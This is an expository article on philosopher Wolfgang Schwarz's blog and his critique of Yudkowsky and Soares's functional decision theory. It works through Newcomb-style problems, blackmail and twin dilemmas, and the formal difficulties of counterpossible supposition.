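# Wo's Weblog and Wolfgang Schwarz's critique of functional decision theory

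## The blog and the decision problems in dispute

Wo's Weblog is the blog of Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who writes on decision theory, logic, probability, language and metaphysics. Decision theory is the study of how someone with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. In 2018 Schwarz published a post criticising functional decision theory (FDT), an account of rational choice by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. The post is his best known among readers interested in AI. The dispute concerns puzzles in which somebody predicts or duplicates a person's choice, and in which people who follow decision theorists' traditional advice tend to fare worse than people who do not.

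### Schwarz and his blog

Schwarz took his doctorate at Bielefeld in 2006 and then spent several years at the Australian National University. He came to Edinburgh in 2015 and has been a lecturer there since 2017. His curriculum vitae lists a German book on the metaphysician David Lewis and a 2021 article in the journal *Mind*, "Objects of Choice", about what a person's options are when making a decision. He has also turned the notes for his Edinburgh course on decision theory into a free textbook.

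The blog's archive goes back to August 2002. Schwarz's earliest entries are mostly about software he had written, including the blogging program and an online tool that tests logical formulas for validity. Within a few months he was posting on Frege, truth and a priori knowledge. By 4 December 2026 the archive held 817 entries, and the newest are about conditionals, degrees of belief, moral fictionalism and an abandoned textbook by Lewis.

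In many entries, Schwarz responds to someone else's paper or book as he reads it. In 2021 he worked through Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which defends a theory Schwarz rejects, and posted his reactions chapter by chapter. In the first post, *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he largely agrees with how Ahmed frames the debate and looks forward to finding out where they disagree. He also writes about problems for causal decision theory, the view he holds, including one that a reader raised in the comments on his FDT critique.

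### The referee report

Schwarz's critique began as a referee report on the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the paper had already been revised once and still had serious problems, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published a lightly edited selection of his complaints in the post *On Functional Decision Theory*. He does not normally make his reports public, but he made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and because he wanted to explain why their theory had received so little attention from academic philosophers. He treats that question separately from why he thinks the theory is wrong.

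Schwarz starts warmly, calling many of Yudkowsky's posts on Less Wrong, the group blog of the "rationalist" community, "gems" and saying he enjoyed the book *Inadequate Equilibria*. The exception is Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory, which he has always struggled with. He does not attribute the paper's rejection to its authors being outsiders. Leading philosophy journals accept fewer than one paper in twenty, and he thought this one could have been published after a few more rounds of work.

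In a May 2020 comment, Schwarz summarized the post as three claims: that FDT is counterintuitive, that the arguments for it do not persuade him, and that the paper he read left the theory formally underdeveloped and presented it badly.

### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

Both sides accept that a rational person maximises expected utility. An option's expected utility is found by multiplying the value, or utility, of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If dollars stand for utility, a 99 per cent chance of a million dollars and a 1 per cent chance of nothing has an expected utility of 990,000.

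The disagreement is over which probabilities to use. In evidential decision theory (EDT) they are ordinary conditional probabilities:

$$EU_{\mathrm{EDT}}(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a,\,x)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an act, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, *U* is utility, and *x* is what the agent has already observed. The agent asks how good the world is likely to be given the news that she does *a*.

Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the news of the act with an intervention:

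$$EU_{\mathrm{CDT}}(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a),\,x)\,U(o)$$

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent imagines intervening to set her act to *a*, which changes everything causally downstream of it and leaves the rest of the world as it was. Schwarz usually puts the idea as a subjunctive supposition, asking how probable the outcome *would* be if she *were* to choose *a*. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook, he traces the split between EDT and CDT to how one sets up a decision table. The states of the world in the table have to be independent of the acts. Taking this to mean probabilistic independence leads to EDT, while taking it to mean causal independence leads to CDT.

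The two formulas usually give the same answer, because an act causes most of the things that correlate with it. They give different answers in Newcomb's Problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million or nothing. The agent may take just the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

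An evidential decision theorist takes one box. Conditional on one-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, the probability is 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and nothing the agent does now changes the probability *p* that the million is in the box. One-boxing is therefore worth 1,000,000*p*, and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever the value of *p*.

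### Schwarz's three cases

Schwarz opens his critique with three cases in which, on the traditional view, a person would be better off irrational.

**Blackmail.** Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmailing him. If she does and he exposes her, his secret comes out too and both of them suffer. Paying would hurt him less, and Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to make the threat. She would have left him alone if he had been the sort of man who would ruin himself out of spite and she had known it. Later in the post, Schwarz gives a stronger version in which the victim can escape ruin by paying one dollar, once. In this version, the blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting how her victims react, and the victim is certain never to be in such a position again, so refusing cannot deter future blackmailers.

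Under CDT the victim should pay, because the threat already exists and his choice can affect only whether he loses a dollar or his reputation. EDT gives the same answer. His knowledge of the threat is part of *x*, and given that knowledge, refusing is conclusive evidence that he will be ruined.

**Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin.** The police have arrested Twinky and her clone. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other or can influence what the other does.

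CDT favours confessing, because it shortens Twinky's sentence whatever the clone does. She serves no time instead of one year if the clone stays silent, and five years instead of ten if the clone confesses. EDT favours silence if the two are enough alike. Let *r* be the probability that the clone does whatever Twinky does. Her expected sentence is *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 10 years given that she stays silent, and *r* × 5 years given that she confesses. Silence gives the shorter expected sentence whenever *r* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and for a clone it should be well above that. Two causal decision theorists who are clones of each other will therefore serve five years each, while two evidential decision theorists who are clones will serve one year each.

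**Newcomb's Problem with Transparent Boxes.** A demon who is very good at predicting people sets two transparent boxes before each participant. The left box contains a thousand dollars. The right box contains a million if the demon predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the participant would take both. The participant can see the contents of both boxes before choosing.

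Here CDT and EDT both favour taking both boxes. An agent who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one; an agent who sees an empty box gets $1,000 or nothing. The evidential argument for one-boxing in the original problem depended on the agent not knowing what the opaque box held, so it no longer applies when the agent can see inside. Nevertheless, almost everyone who takes one box in this experiment gets $1,000,000, while most of those who take both get $1,000.

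### Functional decision theory

Where the traditional view treats the losing choices in these cases as rational and the circumstances as unlucky, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, conclude that the theories are at fault. They propose that an agent should regard her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, one that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act, and should ask which output of that function would lead to the best results. In the notation used above:

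$$EU_{\mathrm{FDT}}(a)=\sum_{o}P\big(o\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)\,U(o)$$

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what. The graph contains causal arrows, as in CDT, but also arrows from mathematical facts to the physical things that reflect them. The formula differs from CDT's in two ways. First, the agent intervenes on the output of her decision function rather than on her bodily act. Second, the observation *x* determines only which output she considers, namely the function's output for someone who sees *x*, whereas in CDT she updates on *x* and then compares her options given what she has learned.

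Calculators illustrate why intervening on a function should make a difference. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, both will display 7336. Neither causes the other to do so, yet it would be odd to imagine one correctly returning a different sum while the other still displayed 7336. Both displays depend on the same function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They hold that an agent stands in this relation to a twin who reasons exactly as she does, and to a predictor with an accurate model of her reasoning. When she imagines her function returning something else, she has to imagine the twin's act and the predictor's forecast changing along with her own act.

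Unlike EDT, FDT ignores mere correlation between an act and an outcome. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist who enjoys smoking abstains, at least on the simplest version of EDT, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so she has no reason to think it would be absent if her decision function returned "abstain".

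With a sufficiently reliable twin or predictor, FDT favours the supposedly irrational choice in all three of Schwarz's cases. Twinky reasons that if the function she shares with her clone returns "confess", both confess and she serves five years, and if it returns "stay silent", both stay silent and she serves one. She therefore stays silent. EDT also favours silence, but because her silence is evidence that her clone stays silent too.

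FDT's advice about blackmail depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing 100,000 dollars, and that Stormy misjudges people with probability *e*, so that she threatens someone who would pay with probability 1 − *e* and someone who would refuse with probability *e*. If Donald's function returns "refuse" when he faces a threat, his expected loss is 100,000*e* dollars. If it returns "pay", his expected loss is 1 − *e* dollars. Refusing is better only if Stormy errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. In a 2022 comment, a reader objected that a follower of FDT will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that the advice depends on the error rate, but replied that his case needs only a blackmailer who is reliable enough without being perfect.

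FDT is at its most distinctive in the transparent-boxes problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares work through using an imaginary agent, Fiona, who follows FDT exactly. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and fills the second box only if she predicts that Fiona would leave the thousand behind *on seeing both boxes full*. Fiona then sees that both boxes are full.

At this point, a causal or evidential decision theorist would assign probability 1 to the million and take both boxes. Fiona instead picks out the variable that represents FDT's output on the input "both boxes full" and considers each of its possible values in turn.

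Suppose it returns "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and Fiona sees the million and takes it. With probability 0.01 the predictor gets it wrong and leaves the box empty. Fiona then sees an empty box, so the function's output for the input "empty" determines what she does. If *q* is the probability that she then takes both boxes and gets a thousand dollars, her expected payoff is 990,000 + 10*q* dollars.

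Now suppose it returns "two boxes". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees that, and Fiona finds the box empty and collects a thousand dollars with probability *q*. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong, and Fiona sees the million and takes 1,001,000 dollars. Her expected payoff is 10,010 + 990*q* dollars. Whatever *q* is, "one box" has an expected payoff more than 970,000 dollars higher, so Fiona leaves the thousand behind.

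The FDT agent does not believe that her choice affects the past, and she does not doubt that the million is in front of her. But when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the second box is probably empty, and her calculation includes that situation even though she can see the money. She is also supposing something mathematically impossible, as if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum, because FDT does in fact return "one box" on that input. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and admit that they have no general account of how to reason from such counterpossible suppositions.

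The two versions of the case differ in what the demon predicts, and this affects what FDT advises. In Schwarz's version, the demon predicts whether the participant will take one box or two. If someone would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box, either prediction would come true, and Schwarz does not specify which one the demon makes. He takes FDT to give a single answer for the problem, so on his reading its followers take one box even when they can see that it is empty, and get nothing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the demon predicts only what Fiona would do on seeing both boxes full. Her choice on seeing an empty box does not affect the prediction, so in that case she takes the thousand dollars, as a causal decision theorist would.

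## Whether functional decision theory gives better advice or better results

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that someone who follows it gets more of what she wants than someone who follows CDT or EDT. Schwarz doubts that this is generally true, and doubts that it would make FDT's advice rational if it were.

### The argument from winning

One of their best examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city for $1,000, which she would have to withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether someone is lying. Once in the city, a follower of CDT would gain nothing by paying, and a follower of EDT would regard paying as bad news. Neither can honestly promise the money, so the driver will probably leave them to die. A follower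 of FDT would pay, so she will probably get a lift. If dying is as bad as losing a million dollars, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and those who wouldn't pay lose $990,000.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both boxes when the boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two problems have the same structure, because in each somebody grants a benefit worth a million only to those she expects to give up a thousand afterwards. They suspect the hitchhiker's case feels different because cheating the driver would be a betrayal, and they put little trust in intuitions that change with the story.

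Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that followers of the rival theories would approve of FDT's policy in advance. Followers of CDT and EDT who knew that the transparent boxes were coming would commit to leaving the thousand dollars behind, while a follower of FDT would leave it without preparing. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the million was there. But Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on how much money each theory's followers get. They write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

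They limit their claim that FDT wins to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. A mind reader who gives a million dollars to whoever follows EDT would not be fair in this sense, and a similar problem could be built against any theory. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, though they admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally.

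### A dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz first replies by appealing to common sense. He thinks the victim in his one-dollar blackmail case would be insane not to pay. A follower of FDT refuses because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz doesn't see how that is relevant to someone who has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill turns a similar thought into the principle that someone who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

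Schwarz concedes that this is "not much of an objection". He thinks refusing to pay is insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational, and he says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The two sides also disagree about how to count the results, so the results don't settle the matter for an undecided reader.

### Two ways of counting

Suppose 100 people who always take one box and 100 people who always take both go through the transparent-box experiment, and the demon predicts 99 in every 100 correctly.

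| | Those who see the million | Those who see an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers who see the same thing, but one-boxers get $979,000 more on average because far more of them find a million. FDT does better if finding the million counts as a result of being a one-boxer, while CDT does better if it counts as part of the situation in which the one-boxer chooses.

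Schwarz grants that the overall average is the right figure for some purposes. An engineer who wanted to build an agent that scores as highly as possible over its lifetime would have to consider which situations the agent's dispositions would get it into. But Schwarz would rather judge a theory of rational choice by comparing results across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", as he put it in a comment in January 2019. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test. He added that he could not prove that his test was more adequate.

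Schwarz gives his reasons in a later post, *Why ain'cha rich?*, where he argues that comparing people's winnings is informative only if they faced the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would take the better meals as evidence for CDT. Likewise, a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing if they had taken only one.

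Arguments from wealth compare people who face the same choice, but it is difficult to say when two people do. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside their control, including what is in the boxes. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, holds fixed what they know when they choose, which puts one-boxers ahead in the original Newcomb's Problem, where nobody can see into the opaque box. Defenders of FDT treat even people who see different amounts of money as facing the same choice. Each method favours the theory of the person who uses it. Schwarz concludes that arguments from wealth, including his own, always beg the question.

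He also shows that such arguments can count against EDT. In an example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before betting, the gambler learns from a perfect predictor whether his bet will win. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox either way, since he would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. On average, he loses 70 cents a game, while a follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and makes 70 cents.

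In a much earlier post, *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz imagines a pensioner who cares only about what he can spend today. Each morning he receives either $100 or $1,000. A psychologist who is right 99 per cent of the time then presents him with a small Newcomb's Problem, with $10 in the transparent box and $100 in the opaque box if she expects him to take only that one. His next day's pension is $1,000 if he takes both boxes and $100 if he takes one. One-boxers average $199 a day and two-boxers $1,011. It would be unfair for the two-boxers to taunt the one-boxers by asking why they aren't rich, because the two-boxers did not choose for the sake of the pension. Schwarz thinks the taunt is just as unfair when one-boxers use it in the original problem. Lewis had conjectured in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that nobody could devise a version of the problem that favoured two-boxers, and Schwarz offers the pension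 case as something close to one.

The pension case is a bigger problem for EDT than for FDT. A follower of FDT would presumably take both boxes, because the function that determines her choice today also determined her choice yesterday, and yesterday's choice set the pension she has just received. She would be as rich as the causal decision theorists. Showing that FDT itself makes people poorer requires a different case.

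### How reliable the blackmailer has to be

A general formula covers any demand, and blackmailers who misjudge payers and refusers at different rates. Suppose that the blackmailer threatens people who would pay with probability *p* and people who would refuse with probability *q*, that she demands *d* dollars, and that ruin costs *L* dollars. Payers then lose *pd* on average and refusers lose *qL*. Refusing has the better average only if

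$$qL<pd.$$

If *p* is 0.99, the demand is $1 and ruin costs $100,000, the limit is about one refuser in 100,000, much the same as in Donald's case. If she threatens everybody, *p* and *q* are equal, and a follower of FDT pays any demand smaller than the cost of ruin.

In a similar example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and mistakenly targets 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse. Refusing therefore costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded, so Fiona refuses. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011 per cent. This must be a misprint for 0.11 per cent, since refusing would cost only $110 at the printed rate.

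In October 2022 a commenter called James raised the blackmailer's fallibility as one of several major mistakes in Schwarz's post. The inequality supports both his objection and Schwarz's answer to it. James quoted Schwarz as assuming only that the blackmailer was "not infallible", whereas the post now adds "but extremely reliable". His complaint was fair to the words he quoted, but all that remains of it under the present wording is that "extremely" has to mean threatening fewer than one refuser in 100,000. A smaller demand makes refusal look more absurd, but it also requires the blackmailer to be more reliable before FDT recommends refusing.

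The calculation works only because a follower of FDT keeps using *p* and *q* after the threat has arrived. If she updated on the threat, both would become 1, and she would pay a dollar to save $100,000. Fiona instead refuses, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. One formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's discussion of the transparent boxes conditions on seeing the full box, which taken literally would favour taking both boxes, but their general definition and their figures leave that condition out.

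James also proposed treating thought experiments like the unit tests that programmers run on their code. Each would take a strategy and return a score, and he claimed that only FDT gets the top score on all of them. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and by his own standard FDT fails every test in his post.

### Whether the victim is real

Other defenders of FDT deny that the victim's situation is already settled when he chooses. A Less Wrong commenter called dxu argued that Schwarz assumes the person facing the blackmailer is real, when he might exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning about what would happen if she made the threat. According to dxu, the person is almost certainly real if he pays, but if he refuses, he is probably hypothetical and his refusal spares his real counterpart the threat.

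When a reader pointed this out to him in May 2020, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu probably meant but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice. dxu's suggestion would be stronger if the blackmailer predicted people's choices by running conscious simulations, because a victim could then wonder whether he was in one. But in that case CDT could also recommend refusing, for some stakes, since a simulated refusal would make the blackmailer leave the real person alone. If the blackmailer instead judges people by their faces or past conduct, the victim has no such reason to doubt that he is real.

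Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, defends FDT without questioning whether the victim exists. He argues that the blackmailer runs the victim's decision procedure in her head when she predicts what he would do, so a victim whose procedure outputs "refuse" will almost never be threatened. Heighn therefore asks which theory one would want to follow, knowing that blackmail might come. His opponent, a blogger called omnizoid, replies in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that this is the wrong question. According to omnizoid, everybody agrees that one-boxers are better off on average, but decision theory is about which acts are rational, not about what kind of agent to be. A commenter on omnizoid's post replied that he would prefer FDT if it made him better off and CDT only let him write in his diary how rational he was.

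*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* partly agrees with omnizoid. On its view, the fact that refusers do better is a reason to become a refuser beforehand, but less clearly a reason to refuse once the threat has come. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, which defends a modified version of FDT, accepts the refuser's occasional ruin because the policy of refusing usually works out well. "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy," it says, and it doubts that the word "rational" settles which of them is right. Schwarz makes a similar admission about neutral premises, though he has no doubt that the victim should pay.

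### Procreation and the dog walker

Schwarz also describes cases in which FDT seems to do worse even by its defenders' own measure. In one, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if following FDT meant not having children, he might well not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, while a follower of CDT in his position has none and is happier.

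As in Blackmail, FDT's advice here depends on the numbers. Suppose that the son values a happy life at 10, a miserable one at 1 and not existing at 0, and that his father would have had children anyway if he did not follow FDT. Let *f* be the probability that the father did follow it. If FDT recommends having children, the son exists and is miserable, for a value of 1. If it recommends against, the son exists only if his father did not follow it, so the expected value is 10(1 − *f*). FDT therefore recommends having children only if *f* is above 0.9. On these figures, Schwarz's "significant probability" of not existing is too weak an assumption, but he could stipulate a higher probability.

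James objected that the case is impossible because the father's own existence did not depend on what he chose, so the son has a reason to have children that his father lacked. Schwarz replied that he had written only that the son has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. James is right if the father knew nothing comparable about his own father. FDT could then give the two men different answers because their beliefs would differ. But if the father had the same evidence about his own father, the two men's choices would be the same in the sense that matters to FDT. This would not require an endless line of such ancestors, because the first of them could have been mistaken.

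In January 2022 another commenter objected that the payoffs change with the theory, because a follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, while a follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and none. This objection relies on FDT's way of evaluating acts, since a son who is already alive will go on existing whatever he decides.

Heighn calls the case unfair because it specifies that the father followed FDT, and he offers a reversed version in which the father followed CDT. He says that in this version followers of FDT live happily without children and followers of CDT do not exist. But a father who followed CDT would have had no children, so a son who followed FDT would not exist either. Heighn's other variant, in which father and son follow the same theory, works better. Families that follow FDT continue in misery, and families that follow CDT die out. FDT wins if people who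 never existed count as losers. Among the sons who do exist, those who follow CDT are still happier.

A simpler example, which does not depend on who exists, came up in the comments on Schwarz's post in May 2020. In Schwarz's retelling, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before paying, she had worked out what FDT would recommend he do on Friday. It recommended returning the money, which amused her so much that she paid $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because he would have $11 if FDT recommended returning it and $10 if it did not. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20, because Alice based her payment on what FDT recommends and not on what Fred himself would do.

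Followers of CDT are therefore $9 better off on average as well as in the situation they face. The commenter, who signed as D, thought the example was fair by any normal definition, since Alice treats Fred the same way whichever theory he follows. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably disagree. In a footnote, they consider a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona. They call it unfair to Fiona, who cannot help acting like her copy, and add that they do not know how to build an equivalent game for every other theory.

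### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case that targets one-boxers directly. In Newcomb's Revenge, a transparent box holds $1,000, and a demon has predicted what the participant would do in the *original* Newcomb's Problem. She has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that he would take both boxes there, and nothing if she predicted that he would take only one. Everyone, including followers of FDT, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is right, people who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

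How much this matters depends on how common such demons are. At 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers in Newcomb's Problem. If the demon in Newcomb's Revenge is equally accurate, one-boxers average $11,000 there and two-boxers $991,000, a difference of $980,000. The gain and loss would therefore nearly cancel if the two problems were equally common. If Newcomb's Revenge were a tenth as common, one-boxers would keep nine-tenths of their advantage. Schwarz considers both problems equally far-fetched and sees no way to tell which of them anyone is more likely to face.

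Yudkowsky and Soares had already set such cases aside as unfair, including one in which a mind reader gives a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's Problem. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon in each rewards a disposition. However, in Newcomb's Problem the demon predicts the choice the participant is about to make, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge she rewards him for what he would do in a different situation. This difference fits Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness, but it does not help someone who recommends FDT as the theory to give a daughter or build into a machine, because a million dollars lost to an unfair demon still counts against lifetime results.

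Schwarz also objects to the definition of a fair problem. It requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour, and he asks what "depend" means. If it means that the behaviour is evidence for the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would change if the agent acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's Problem is itself unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz can find a reading on which FDT does best in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

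A commenter on Schwarz's post made a more practical argument in April 2023. The commenter wrote that people constantly judge one another's character to decide how far to trust them, and reward those who would not abuse the trust. The commenter argued that such dealings resemble Newcomb's Problem, while demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. Schwarz did not dispute that such demons are rare, but he wondered how much of the case for FDT assumes that people care only about money, pleasure or time in prison, when they also care about others and about doing the right thing. He had already allowed in his critique that FDT might well leave purely selfish people better off over a lifetime in a world like ours, though he still thought its advice about the dollar insane.

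## Whether functional decision theory is clearly defined and properly argued

In much of his referee report, Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper neither defines FDT clearly nor argues for it properly. These objections would apply even if Yudkowsky and Soares were right that it is rational to refuse to pay the blackmailer the dollar.

### What the agent has to imagine

Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between asking what would happen if the agent took one box and asking what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Their general definition of expected utility uses the probability of each outcome in a scenario where the agent performs an act after making certain observations. Their formula for FDT instead uses the probability of each outcome given that the function returns that act, whether or not the agent gets to perform it.

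Blackmail shows that asking what would happen if the victim refused is different from asking what would happen if FDT recommended refusing. Suppose that the demand is $1, ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in a million. If the victim refused, he would lose $100,000, because the threat has already arrived. If FDT recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably have left him alone, and his expected loss would be ten cents. But nearly all the situations used to calculate the ten cents contain no threat, so he has nothing to refuse in them. FDT therefore rates the act of refusing mainly by situations in which nobody refuses. These cannot be the situations that would arise if he refused, since it is trivially true that if he refused, he would refuse.

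Schwarz adds that if Yudkowsky and Soares did mean the ordinary question about the act, FDT would be a version of CDT, since many causal decision theorists define expected utility by what would happen if the agent chose the act. They would also have to defend their reading of the English sentence. Someone who can see that the right-hand box is empty would naturally say that she would get nothing if she took only that box. Schwarz allows that with a very reliable predictor there is another reading, pointed out by the philosopher Terry Horgan, on which one reasons back from the choice to the prediction and answers "a million". But he thinks that how much money one-boxers make in the long run has no bearing on what the sentence means. He advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about "if you took one box" and discuss only what FDT recommends.

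### Supposing something impossible

That advice makes the theory clearer, but the agent still has to make a counterpossible supposition whenever she considers an output that FDT does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes a mathematical sentence and revises the agent's beliefs as if it were true. They do not know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing what else would change. They describe working out such graphs from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

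Schwarz doubts that any familiar kind of supposition can be used to work out what would happen if FDT returned a different output. Mathematicians accept "if A were so, B would be so" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd, which is how they prove things by contradiction. Write 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and suppose that FDT returns 2 where it really returns 1. Then 1 = 2, so 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. An empty box would contain a million dollars and a full one would contain nothing, so the agent could not compare her options.

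He also doubts that the agent's revised beliefs would form a probability function. Someone with coherent probabilities cannot be certain of some premises and reject what they entail. When the agent supposes that FDT returns "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since she could not calculate anything otherwise. But arithmetic and the definition of FDT together entail that it returns "one box". She is like someone who is certain of the rules of addition and also certain that 6288 and 1048 make 7337 rather than 7336.

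It is also unclear which of the function's other outputs should stay fixed when one changes. For example, two blackmailers might each be able to do $100,000 of damage. One threatens everybody and demands $90,000. The other demands $20,000 and threatens only people who would pay her. If the agent can change her answer to the first blackmailer alone, paying costs $90,000 and refusing costs $100,000, so she should pay. If her answer to the second must change too, paying costs $110,000 and refusing costs $100,000, so she should refuse. She would then turn down a good deal because of what she would do in a different problem.

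Yudkowsky and Soares are inconsistent about whether varying an agent's output in one situation also changes her outputs in others. In the transparent-boxes problem, Fiona varies what she does on seeing a full box but holds fixed her response to an empty one. In an example about exercise, she assumes that if she goes to the gym this week she will keep going, because next week's decision is similar. They give no rule for when two decisions are similar enough. Their preferred version of FDT, mentioned in a footnote, chooses a whole policy, with an act for every possible observation. That would settle what happens to the other outputs within one problem, but not across different problems.

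They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas Fiona has to suppose that FDT doesn't return "one box" while being almost certain that it does. Abram Demski, who works on related decision theories, gives a better reply in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that every theory faces the problem eventually, since an agent that is a computer program may be able to prove what it will do. He still calls the problem so serious that it would be damning if another approach could avoid it.

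### Schwarz's simpler supposition

Schwarz does not see why the agent has to suppose anything impossible. She could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Some possible people take one box and others take two, so she can suppose either about herself without contradiction, and her beliefs can stay coherent.

This change would preserve FDT's advice about blackmail and transparent boxes when the predictor has studied the agent, because if the agent had been a different sort of person, the predictor would have found that out. It would alter the advice where FDT relies on what other people's decision procedures return. In Procreation, the father would not have been a different kind of person even if his son had been. Fred could keep Alice's $9, since she paid him based on what FDT recommends, not his character. Twinky would lose her reason to stay silent unless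 she also held fixed that her clone resembles her.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because she would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts it will behave like the new one. This objection is good if the twin or the predictor has no causal connection to her, but much weaker if the predictor examined her in person.

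### Joyce's representation theorem

Decision theorists appeal to representation theorems as well as to judgements about cases. These theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks her options as if she were maximising expected utility. A theorem in James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* covers both CDT and EDT, because it leaves open how the agent should suppose that she performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it also covers FDT, since FDT differs from CDT only in what the agent should suppose.

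Schwarz replies that FDT violates the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem. The first is that the agent's probabilities must be coherent when she supposes that she performs an act, and they arguably aren't when the supposition is counterpossible. The second is that the act must be certain on the supposition that she performs it. In the blackmail case above, if we suppose that FDT recommends refusing, the probability that the victim refuses is only one in a million, because in all other cases he receives no threat.

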